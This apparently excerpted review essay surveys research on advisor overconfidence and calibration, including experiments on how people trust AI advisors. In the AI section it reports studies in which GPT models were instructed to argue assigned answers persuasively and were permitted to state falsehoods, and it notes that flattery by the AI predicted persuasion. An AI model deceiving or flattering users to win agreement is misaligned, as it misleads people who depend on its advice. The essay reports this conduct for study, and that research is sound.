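Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, because people don't judge them more harshly for giving realistically uncertain advice. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that advisors gain little by claiming certainty. An advisor who says "85%" when the honest figure is 57% is overconfident but still admits uncertainty. The evidence doesn't rule out that such an advisor would gain, and Price and Stone's experiments suggest that many would.

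The conclusion may also not apply outside sports, where fans know that favourites sometimes lose and expect a sensible forecaster to allow for it. A patient who thinks a scan should give a definite answer might react worse to "there is a 57% chance" than a baseball fan does.

### A best guess with a range

People can rate an advisor highly and still ignore the advice, so ratings alone don't show whether uncertainty changes what people do. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured this in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which covers 12 studies with 17,615 participants.

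In a typical study, participants predicted how many points two football teams would score in total. They then saw a prediction from a statistical model, such as 45 points. For half of them, the model also gave a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Participants decided whether to submit their own number or the model's, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more often when it came with a range, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The result didn't depend on the width of the range, the quality of the advice, or whether participants knew how the advisor had done before. The advisor was human in two studies and a statistical model in the other ten, so the studies provide less evidence about human advisors than their number suggests.

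Gaertig and Simmons offer two possible reasons for the effect. Advisees who know that the future is uncertain may trust an advisor more for admitting it. The range may also persuade them because they can check their own answer against it, whether or not they admire the advisor's honesty. Someone who guessed 70 points can see that this is unlikely according to the model, because its range is 30 to 60. If they had seen only the best guess of 45, they wouldn't have known whether a 25-point difference was large.

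Research outside sport has found similar results. In studies by Joslyn and LeClerc that Gaertig and Simmons review, people trusted scientists' projections of temperature or sea level more when the projections included a 90% range.

Clients may still be unhappy with only a range. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* finds that council planners usually want a single population figure for each year. One reason it gives is that they have to explain the figures to elected politicians, which is easier with one number. An advisor can meet that need by giving both a best guess and a range, as the advisors in the 2023 studies did.

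The ranges in these studies were also better than those most people produce, which tend to be far too narrow. Gaertig and Simmons calculated theirs from past results, betting odds or published models. An advisor could gain trust by giving a range that is too narrow, and the client would have no immediate way to tell.

### "It is uncertain" and "I am uncertain"

The source of the doubt also affects how people judge the person who admits it. Researchers call uncertainty external when nobody can know the answer in advance, as with a coin toss, and internal when the person could find it out, as when a doctor is unsure of the right dose.

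Løhre and Teigen's conference poster, *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, reports an experiment with 259 people that compared "I am uncertain" with "It is uncertain". Participants read about leaders who had to choose between two options, such as two innovation projects. Some leaders said "I am quite uncertain which option has the greater promise", and others said "It is quite uncertain". The rest expressed certainty, using either the "I" or the "It" wording. All the leaders then chose an option.

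Overall, participants rated leaders who expressed certainty as more competent than leaders who expressed uncertainty. It made no real difference whether a leader said "I am certain" or "It is certain". But participants rated leaders who said "It is uncertain" much higher than those who said "I am uncertain", by 0.97 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 83% of people who read "It is uncertain" would have rated the leader above the average for "I am uncertain".

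A second experiment, with 221 people, provided weaker support. When the leader made a choice, the advantage of "It is uncertain" was only 0.29 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Participants thought better of leaders who decided to gather more information, and in general the source of the doubt didn't affect their ratings. They tended to expect more information to reduce internal doubt but not external doubt. People may therefore accept "I'm not sure" more readily from someone who is going to find out than from someone who is about to act anyway.

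Most participants said they would prefer leaders to report uncertainty honestly, but a large minority preferred leaders to play it down and appear confident.

The participants judged leaders making their own decisions, so the results may not fully apply to advisors. The results fit some of the 2018 findings, in which "There is a 57% chance" did better than a flat prediction, "I am X% confident" did about the same, and "I am not sure but" did worse. "The Cubs will probably win" doesn't fit, because participants rated it lower even though it doesn't refer to the speaker's own knowledge.

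Advisors can abuse this preference by presenting their own ignorance as uncertainty in the world. "The market is unpredictable" sounds better than "I haven't read the accounts", and a client often can't tell which is true. External doubt is believable only to the extent that a better-informed advisor would also be unsure. The year the Suez Canal opened is known, for example, so an advisor who says "It is uncertain" is misrepresenting their own ignorance.

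### What a calibrated advisor gives up

Before any outcome is known, calibrated advisors can keep more of the advantages of confidence than the early experiments suggested. They can speak firmly and give a best guess with a percentage or a range, without claiming more than they know. Clients in these studies generally accepted advice given this way.

Calibrated advisors do have to give up high probabilities on hard questions. The advisor in the opening example says "90% sure" on ten questions and "50% sure" on ten others, and is right as often as those numbers imply. On the first ten, this advisor is at little or no disadvantage against a rival who claims certainty, and may even seem more believable. On the other ten, the advisor can offer only even odds, while a rival who says "90%" every time seems to have an answer. Being calibrated is therefore a small disadvantage for an advisor whose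 clients mostly ask easy questions, and a much larger one for an advisor who forecasts elections or share prices.

Calibrated advisors also can't attribute their doubt to the world being unpredictable when they are unsure because they haven't done the research. The honest answer is then "I don't know yet", which is the kind of doubt that people judge most harshly. Offering to find out before giving advice should soften that judgment, if people treat advisors as they treated the leaders in Løhre and Teigen's second experiment.

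It is hard to say how much advisors lose by expressing doubt. In the first experiment by Tenney and her colleagues, the candidate who expressed caution in words started 1.20 points behind the confident one, but he had said that he probably scored below average, which is an admission of poor ability. An advisor who says "There is a 70% chance that this will work" admits much less and should lose less.

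Looking hesitant hurts an advisor more overall than stating a doubt in words. In the same experiment, the candidate who only looked timid started 1.05 points behind, nearly as far as the one who stated his doubt. When the poor scores came out, the timid-looking candidate lost another 0.62 points, while the one who had stated his doubt lost nothing. An unsure advisor will be rated lower at first for showing doubt either way, but can expect credit for it later only if the client knows exactly what the doubt was about.

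## Whether competition between advisors punishes overconfidence

Advisors who admit doubt risk losing clients to rivals who don't. But competition might also help them, because a client who loses money on a confident tip can go to someone else next time, and rivals have reason to point out each other's mistakes. If clients keep buying advice and remember who was right, overconfident advisors may do well at first but should gradually lose business to calibrated ones.

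Competition between advisors punishes overconfidence only if clients penalise confident mistakes more than they reward confidence. Overconfident advisors then have to either tone down their claims or lose so much business that they leave the market.

### Selling advice with and without rivals

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three studies in which advisors tried to sell their advice. Advisors competed for buyers in the first study, and each had a single customer in the second. They were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals.

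An early *New Scientist* report, quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, described the experiment. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor had chosen.

The more confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Precision is a form of confidence here, because someone who says a stranger weighs between 150 and 160 lb claims to know more than someone who says between 140 and 180 lb. This trend disappeared when buyers could only choose whether to buy from a single advisor.

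According to *New Scientist*, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong in earlier rounds, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on the customers, arguing that people who reward confidence and don't penalise mistakes enough are "getting what they paid for".

Competition plausibly encourages advisors to exaggerate. An advisor with one potential buyer and no rivals only has to seem better than no advice. If the buyer expects to be right 30% of the time without advice, an advisor who honestly says "60% sure" is worth paying for. But if three rivals say 70%, 80% and 90%, the honest advisor may sell nothing, and the easiest way to compete is to claim more confidence.

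In Radzevick and Moore's third study, competition still increased overconfidence when the advisors varied in quality. Better advisors could have stood out through their results, so buyers arguably had more reason to track accuracy than if all the advisors had been about equally good.

Eight rounds may have been too few for the buyers' penalties to build up. By the earlier calculation, even an ideal advisee needs about 13 checked answers to catch an advisor who claims 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time. The result therefore applies best to markets where clients buy advice only a few times. Clients who use the same advisors for years would have a better chance of detecting overconfidence.

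### Advisors who exaggerate when it costs them

Advisors might not respond even if clients penalised overconfidence enough. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, had 216 online participants make ten predictions about whether a stock would reach a certain price. They stated their confidence each time, from 50% to 100%, and then learned whether they were right. Some participants predicted privately, while others advised a partner, who saw their confidence and decided whether to pay for the prediction. Each sale earned the advisor a ticket in a $50 draw.

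The partner was really an algorithm. Van Zant based it on the choices of 101 people who had played the same role, then adjusted it so that overconfidence would lose more than it gained. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of selling the first prediction by 5%. For later predictions, confidence made no difference if the previous prediction had been right, but each extra point lowered the odds of a sale by 5% if the previous prediction had been wrong.

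Suppose an advisor who says "70% sure" has a one-in-three chance of making a sale. Saying "90% sure" instead raises the chance of selling the first prediction to about 57%, but lowers the chance of a sale after a mistake to about 15%. Participants were right 53% of the time. An advisor with that record would raise the chance of a sale by 24 percentage points in the first round, then lose an average of about 8.5 points in each later round. The early advantage would be gone after three more rounds.

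Van Zant's advisors exaggerated anyway, and were more overconfident than the private group by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was still there in the tenth round. Only the private group lowered their confidence after a mistake, but the difference between the two groups' reactions wasn't statistically significant.

The exaggeration didn't gain the advisors any influence overall. By the last round, they had made an average of three sales in nine attempts, and less confident advisors would have had a better chance of making the next one. The overconfident advisors may not have noticed this because the algorithm copied the unpredictability of real customers. But they remained more overconfident than the private group even when the feedback showed a fairly strong link between overconfidence and lost sales.

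Having an audience explains only a small part of the overconfidence in this experiment. Participants were 81% confident on average, 28 points above their accuracy. The private group was clearly overconfident too, and the advisors were only a few points more so.

Van Zant's other experiments and a survey of professional advisors suggest that advisors overstated their confidence to promote themselves, rather than because they had fooled themselves or wanted to help. Advisors stated more confidence than they privately felt when they knew others would judge their competence and when looking competent was in their interest.

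Even if advisors never learn from penalties, penalties could still improve the market by making overconfident advisors lose enough clients to go out of business. Van Zant's experiment couldn't show this, because every advisor stayed for all ten rounds and had no rival the customer could switch to.

### What advisors think clients want

Advisors may also misjudge what clients will reward. Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the tradeoff between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, studied this with stories about a small clothing business. Some participants played the owner and compared two analysts' forecasts. Others played an analyst and chose between two forecasting methods.

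In the first two experiments, the two forecasts were for sales to rise by 5% and by 1%. The more confident forecast came with 80% certainty and the other with 76%. The more confident forecast was the more optimistic one for some participants and the less optimistic one for others.

Owners said which analyst they would hire again, and analysts said which method would make the client more likely to hire them again. The answers ran from 1 to 9, with numbers above 5 favouring the more confident forecast:

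| Participants | Confident forecast is more optimistic | Confident forecast is less optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, first experiment | 6.46 | 5.40 |
| Analysts, second experiment | 7.67 | 3.84 |
| Owners, third experiment | 6.28 | 6.54 |
| Analysts, third experiment | 7.87 | 5.70 |

Analysts greatly overestimated how much owners cared about good news. In the third experiment, which used different forecasts and included both roles, optimism did not significantly affect whom owners would hire again. The second experiment suggests that analysts' beliefs about owners can affect the advice they give. Analysts strongly preferred the more certain method when it gave the better news (7.66), but had no clear preference when it gave the worse news (4.60).

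The participants were online volunteers imagining themselves as analysts, and professionals may know their clients better. But if professionals make the same mistake, competition could lead them to offer less reliable forecasts that clients don't even prefer.

### Why a good reputation can conflict with honesty

The problems described so far arise because clients like confidence too much or advisors misread clients. Economists have shown that advisors can have reason to mislead even when clients see every outcome and draw the right conclusions from it. They call this "reputational cheap talk". "Cheap talk" means statements that can be made without expense or effort, and "reputational" refers to the speaker's wish to look well informed.

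In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) use two types of forecaster, one better informed than the other, to illustrate the problem. Suppose that half of all analysts always read a company's prospects correctly and the other half do no better than a coin toss. No analyst knows which type they are. Four companies in five make a profit, but an analyst studying a particular company finds evidence pointing to a loss.

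Such evidence is right 75% of the time on average, since half the analysts are always right and half are right half the time. This isn't enough to outweigh the high starting chance of a profit, which is now

(0.8 × 0.25) ÷ (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.20 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Now suppose that clients assume the analyst reports the evidence honestly. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, they know that the analyst is the coin-tossing type. If it turns out to be right, the chance that the analyst is the good type rises from one half to two thirds:

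0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The analyst can work out the reputation to expect from each forecast by multiplying the chance of being right by two thirds:

| Forecast | Chance of being right | Clients' average belief that the analyst is good |
|---|---|---|
| "Profit", against the evidence | 57% | 38% |
| "Loss", as the evidence suggests | 43% | 29% |

An analyst who wants to look informed should therefore say "profit". This is still the analyst's best guess, but the client never learns that the chance of a profit has fallen from 80% to 57%, which could matter a great deal to an investor. Clients who understand the analyst's incentives will learn nothing from the forecast, because the analyst would have said "profit" whatever the evidence.

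If only 60% of companies made a profit, evidence of a loss would lower the chance of a profit to one third, so forecasting a loss would be better for the analyst's reputation. In this two-outcome example, analysts can be honest only if the more common outcome is at most 75% likely, which is how often an average analyst is right. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when evidence can vary in strength across many levels, complete honesty almost always breaks down.

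Asking for a more detailed estimate doesn't necessarily help. In some of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, forecasters know how good they are and clients expect them to report their honest estimates. Better forecasters have better evidence, so their honest estimates tend to be further from what everyone expected in advance. A forecaster can then look better by exaggerating how far their own estimate is from that expectation. Concern for reputation can push advisors towards the conventional answer or towards overconfidence, depending on what they know about their own ability and what clients expect them to report.

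### Rivals in theory

Adding rivals may not change how advisors behave. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters who have independent evidence and care about how they compare with others behave just as they would alone. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this research, describes the same result. But this result may not apply when only the winner gets a reward.

A winner-takes-all contest can encourage overconfidence. Suppose two forecasters both know an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a prize goes to whoever comes closer to the outcome. If one says 70%, the other can say 71% and win 70% of the time. The first then has reason to say 72%, and so on until both claim 100%. Neither gains by going back to an honest 70%, because that forecast would win only if the event didn't happen, which is 30% of the time.

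Scoring the forecasts by squared distance wouldn't prevent this, because whoever is closer also has the smaller squared distance. A 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler reaches a similar conclusion, according to LeCompte, who summarises investment research. In their model, forecasters have reason to state extreme probabilities when their rewards depend on their rivals' accuracy as well as their own.

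*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) offers a more hopeful model. A client has to choose between an expert who knows the answer and a "quack" who knows nothing, and both want to be chosen. The client can rule out some answers as impossible. If the client can rule out only one advisor's answer, the client chooses the other advisor.

If both answers are possible, the client chooses the one further from the middle of the range. Middling answers are more likely to pass the client's check, so both advisors are tempted to play safe. Favouring extreme answers removes that temptation without encouraging exaggeration, so the expert does best by telling the truth.

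The model shows that competition can keep an expert honest if clients compare the advice with something they know. Real clients may not manage this. Hörner and Onuchic cite experiments in which many people failed to tell an expert from a populist. The result also doesn't show that clients should favour confident advisors, because someone can give an extreme answer while being quite unsure of it, and the expert in the basic version of the model is never unsure.

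### Reputation in the laboratory

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, turned the two-type example into a game with 94 participants. A reporter saw the outer colour of a ball, blue or orange, and reported it to an evaluator. The ball's hidden core was also blue or orange. In balls from one urn, the core always matched the outside, while in balls from the other, the outside gave no clue to the core.

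The evaluator saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher. The core had a 60% chance of being blue in some rounds and an 80% chance in others. Reporters who saw orange could claim to have seen blue, but those who saw blue had to say so.

Once they had some experience, reporters planned to be honest 49% of the time when the chance of a blue core was 60%, and 37% of the time when it was 80%. As the theory predicted, they were less honest when one outcome was much more likely. But they planned to be dishonest about half the time even in the 60% rounds, where honesty paid slightly better.

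The evaluators' average estimates in those rounds help explain why blue looked safer:

| Report | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (the likelier colour) | 54% | 35% |
| Orange | 59% | 15% |

Evaluators penalized reporters much more for a wrong orange report than for a wrong blue one. This was reasonable because orange reports were always honest, so a wrong one meant the ball had come from the uninformative urn. But advisors who expect to be judged this way may prefer a conventional answer to one that could expose them as uninformed.

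Evaluators were worse at judging when to trust reporters. Their estimates implied that reporters were more honest in the 80% rounds, but reporters were actually less honest in those rounds. When computers replaced the evaluators and treated every report as honest, honest plans became 17 percentage points more common in the 60% rounds but no more common in the 80% rounds. Computers that started without a fixed view of reporters' honesty and learned from experience did not change honesty in either type of round.

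Meloso and colleagues recommend making experts' past accuracy more prominent than their advice, and rewarding accuracy directly. They expect this to work best when the outcome is hard to predict. The experiment supports their view that reputation alone is a weak safeguard. But it doesn't test whether competition makes advisors better calibrated, because the reporters had no rivals and couldn't state a percentage.

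### Evidence from public predictions

Overconfidence is hard to study in real markets because much advice is too vague to score and researchers can't see what advisors privately believe. Studies that measure both accuracy and audience are especially useful but rare. Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence*, a blog post, describes one that tracked how many followers people gained as they made predictions. More accurate people gained slightly more followers, but confidence had nearly three times the effect.

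This result agrees with Radzevick and Moore's finding that buyers noticed accuracy but cared more about confidence. It is weaker evidence, because confident people may also be more entertaining or post more often, and because following someone is free. A person might follow a bold pundit for enjoyment without ever betting on the predictions.

### What a market needs before calibration pays

Radzevick and Moore's buyers came back eight times and still favoured confidence, so repeat business alone isn't enough to punish overconfidence. Clients also need records of how confident each advisor was, because they can't detect overconfidence from a list of correct predictions alone.

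The records also have to cover comparable questions. A tipster who backs only strong favourites might be right 85% of the time, while one who predicts close matches is right 60% of the time. The second may know more about the sport, but nobody can tell from the records unless both tipsters predict the same matches.

Clients then have to look at the records, though perhaps not all of them. Suppose that a calibrated advisor and an overconfident one share a market. Among clients who don't look, two thirds choose the overconfident advisor, as in Price and Stone's experiments. If everyone who does look chooses the calibrated one, that advisor gets half the market once a quarter of clients look:

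0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5

Even a quarter may be hard to reach if clients have to check for themselves, because Sah and colleagues found that people check confident advisors less. A published record would help, since one person could check each prediction once for every client.

If all the business goes to the top-ranked advisor, advisors have the same reason to exaggerate as the two forecasters competing for a prize. Paying each advisor according to their own squared-distance score would instead make honest percentages the best strategy. The tournament forecasters that Moore and colleagues studied were scored regularly and were close to calibrated on average. But they had no clients to win over, so it isn't clear whether they would stay that way if they had to sell their forecasts.

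## Experiments with AI advisors

Many people now consult an AI assistant several times a day. If they keep using the same one and find out which answers were right, they have more chances to learn how reliable it is than most clients get with a lawyer or an analyst. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much people learn this way, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Most of the advisors were large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

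### An advisor that was always wrong

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two answers to choose from, and students rated their confidence in their choice from 0% (a pure guess) to 100%. The questions were hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% right. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball.

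Each student then discussed five of the questions in a text chat with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time for one group, half the time for another and never for a third. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

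The fifth question measured how this record affected students' reliance on the model. For each student, the researchers chose a question that the student had been very unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's original answer. The model was right on this question for about half the students, regardless of its record.

A second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that students got no feedback. The table shows how often students ended up with the model's answer on the fifth question:

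| Model's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students were told whether the model's answers were right, they clearly relied more on the model that had always been right than on the one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model's record made no difference to how much they relied on it, even after four wrong answers in a row.

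Some of the students counted in the 61% would have changed their answers anyway. They were only about 21% sure of their original answers, and someone who is nearly guessing may well choose differently the second time. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a random switch as (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is the student's original confidence, which gives about 40% here. The 61% rate for the always-wrong model is significantly higher.

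Students rated this model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the model that had always been right, yet most still ended up agreeing with it. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and influence in their photograph experiments.

The students without feedback did notice some of the bad advice. During the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if the model was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But rejecting one answer didn't make them more suspicious of the next. On the fifth question, which they knew little about, they relied on both models equally.

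Pescetelli and Yeung found that people can learn about advisors without feedback by noticing who agrees with them when they feel sure. The design of Jones and colleagues' experiment largely ruled this out. For each student, they chose four questions the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. In every group, the model agreed with the student on two of the four, so students couldn't judge its accuracy by whether it agreed with them. Outside the experiment, people's confident answers are probably right more than half the time, so they may catch some errors on familiar subjects. But people often ask about things they don't know, and they are less likely to catch errors then.

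### Why the headline figures differ

The paper's abstract gives different percentages, which come from the final question of the third experiment and are not averages over all four. People with feedback followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%, while people without feedback followed them 38% and 48% of the time.

In that experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. This removed a weakness of the earlier comparison, which came from two experiments run at different times. Students were also much harder to persuade on the final question, because the model always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average.

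By the same formula, only about 3% of students would have switched by chance. With the always-wrong model and feedback, the switching rate was about 18 percentage points above chance (21% against 3%), compared with 21 points in the first experiment (61% against 40%). Relative to chance, the two results are closer than the raw rates are, although the 18-point difference was not quite statistically significant.

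Half the students had no conversation at all and saw only a one-line hint, "The correct answer is", followed by an answer. The full results for the final question were:

| Model's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer a bad advisor. Without feedback, students again failed to tell the two models apart.

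Only 17% of students overall followed a bare hint, which sounded certain but gave no reasons, compared with 42% who followed the model after a conversation. The hint's certainty was not enough to change most students' minds about something they felt sure of. The experiment didn't include a hedged hint for comparison, so it can't show whether sounding certain helped at all.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advice starts high and falls when people see errors, and that a good record does little to raise it. Their first two experiments support this conclusion, because students without feedback relied on every model about as much as students with feedback relied on the best one. The conclusion also fits the presumption of calibration.

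The third experiment fits it less well. Students followed the always-right model 67% of the time if they had seen its record and 38% if they hadn't. With about 50 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing a good record may add little when people are already willing to defer, but it seems to make them more likely to follow an advisor when they already hold a firm opinion of their own.

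### AI advisors against human ones

In the fourth experiment, 263 participants recruited online received advice from either another participant or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The advisor had been right on all four earlier questions or on half of them, and all 263 got feedback.

Across all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. The difference appeared on the first question, when 83% of people who disagreed with the AI accepted its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with the human advisor.

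This doesn't mean that people trust an advisor more because it is an AI. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of advisor they had. Of those who talked to the AI, 94% guessed correctly, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. Those who made this mistake were not significantly more likely to be persuaded than the others who talked to a person.

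The AI's arguments were better, or at least looked better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. Even when defending the correct answer, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, while the AI did so in about 5%. The researchers assigned each human advisor an answer to defend, and about half the time it was one the advisor had originally rejected. The comparison is therefore between GPT-5 and untrained strangers in a debate, and it is weak evidence of how people would choose between an AI and their doctor.

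A good record helped the AI advisor much more than it helped human advisors. On the final question, 90% accepted the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. This is possibly because people expect software to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past errors as a better guide to its future ones. If so, seeing mistakes would reduce users' trust in an AI advisor more than in a human one.

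Jones and colleagues also combined data from all four experiments to see when people could resist false claims. Among people who were 90% sure of their original answer, the AI did about 17 percentage points better when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. People who were 50% sure needed advice most but were least able to tell whether it was good, with a difference of about one point.

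Flattery early in a conversation predicted that the AI would persuade the person, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't show that it was the cause. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who scored higher on a similar measure had a stronger preference for the overconfident advisor.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they varied the advisor's accuracy but not how confident it sounded, so they can't show whether a hedging model would have lost less trust after four mistakes. The models also had instructions to persuade, which made them more like salespeople than ordinary assistants, and no real assistant is wrong every time. Three of the four samples were psychology students at one institution, and those three experiments used GPT-4.5, which is no longer available.

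### Changing the AI's confidence but not its accuracy

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept an AI's accuracy constant and varied the confidence it displayed. Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and made a final decision. The "AI" was a fixed list of answers, 70% of which were right. Its average confidence was 60% for some participants, 70% for others and 80% for the rest.

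In the first experiment, 126 people judged ten practice photographs without feedback and then 30 more. In the second, another 126 people learned during the practice whether each of their decisions was right and, at the end of it, how accurate the AI had been. The researchers also told them at the start whether the AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident", and explained what that meant. Neither group got feedback on the last 30 photographs.

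| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people followed the AI more when it expressed more confidence. Those given the overconfident AI trusted it about as much as others trusted the calibrated one, and only 26% of them recognised that it was overconfident. They adopted its wrong answers 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those given the calibrated AI.

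With help, 74% of participants recognised the overconfidence, and the overconfident AI lost its extra influence. Participants also trusted it less than the calibrated AI. Both sides of the dispute over human advisors would have predicted the result for participants who had no help, but the result for those who had help supports the calibration hypothesis.

It is weaker support than it looks, because the feedback alone could hardly have exposed this AI. It made three mistakes in ten practice answers. That record is only about 1.3 times as likely from an advisor who is right 70% of the time as from one who is right 80% of the time:

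(0.7⁷ × 0.3³) ÷ (0.8⁷ × 0.2³) ≈ 1.3

By the method used earlier for human advisors, a person would have to check more than a hundred answers to reach 20-to-1 odds that an AI was overstating its confidence by ten points. Participants therefore probably penalised the AI mainly because of the explicit warning. The experiment shows that people will penalise an AI when told it is overconfident, but not that they can discover this from outcomes.

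Participants who got help also trusted the underconfident AI less than the calibrated one. They rated their trust in its accuracy at 4.42, the same as for the overconfident AI, compared with 5.01 for the calibrated AI. In the witness experiments, by contrast, people didn't penalise a witness who had doubted a correct answer. The participants' reaction is also strange because the warning had explained that an "unconfident" AI is right more often than it claims. They may have taken the word as a criticism.

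Exposing the miscalibration barely changed participants' gain in accuracy. They accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. The advice was right 70% of the time throughout, so an advisee could trust the AI less for its overconfidence and still be no better off. Participants would have done better to keep using the answers and subtract ten points from the AI's stated confidence.

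### After a run of confident errors

An earlier study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), examined how long the damage to trust from confident errors lasts. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then saw the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

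The AI was normally right 70% of the time and was surer when it was right. For one group, however, it gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, with between 70% and 100% confidence each time. These people's average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw no such run. The researchers then varied the length of the run:

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Total winnings after the errors |
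|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

One confident error by the AI had no clear effect on people's bets. Five in a row reduced bets by more than a cent, and they still hadn't recovered more than 25 questions later, even though the AI had gone back to normal. Longer runs of errors didn't lower bets further, but people won less money. Five correct answers in a row, given with very low confidence, also reduced bets, but by less.

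These results are often relevant to claims that overconfidence destroys trust in AI, but the design can't separate the effect of overconfidence from that of inaccuracy. The AI would normally have made one or two mistakes in five answers, so people who saw five confident errors also saw more errors than usual. Five hesitant errors might have reduced trust by a similar amount. Sah and colleagues compared confident and hesitant errors, but with human advisors.

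The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. People bet on their own judgment of whether the AI's answer was right, so someone certain that it was wrong could also bet 10 cents. Lower bets may mean that people no longer knew how to interpret the AI's confidence, rather than that they expected its answers to be wrong.

Feedback can also build trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, a 2021 study of prediction tasks, found that trust generally rose over time as people saw an AI perform accurately. But trust fell after someone trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have alone. People then made less use of the AI, and because it was better than them on average, their next prediction tended to be worse too.

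Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that both high and low trust can lead even experts to misjudge an AI's advice. Doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms with help from a simulated AI, saw the correct diagnosis each time and reported how far they trusted the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

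That AI was well calibrated, but a doctor could still lose trust in it after a few unlucky cases. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct for this by giving users reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across their tasks. The approach differs from waiting for users to work out the AI's reliability from its record.

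### Whether people respond to calibrated numbers

If users reward calibration, they should trust an AI more when the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real predictions from a neural network. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people saw the predicted chance that a loan would be repaid and decided whether to approve it. Each participant judged 20 cases and saw the outcome of each.

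Some participants saw the network's original percentages, which were off by about 9 points on average for rain and 6 for loans. Others saw corrected percentages that were off by less than one point. The correction changed neither how much people said they trusted the system nor how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

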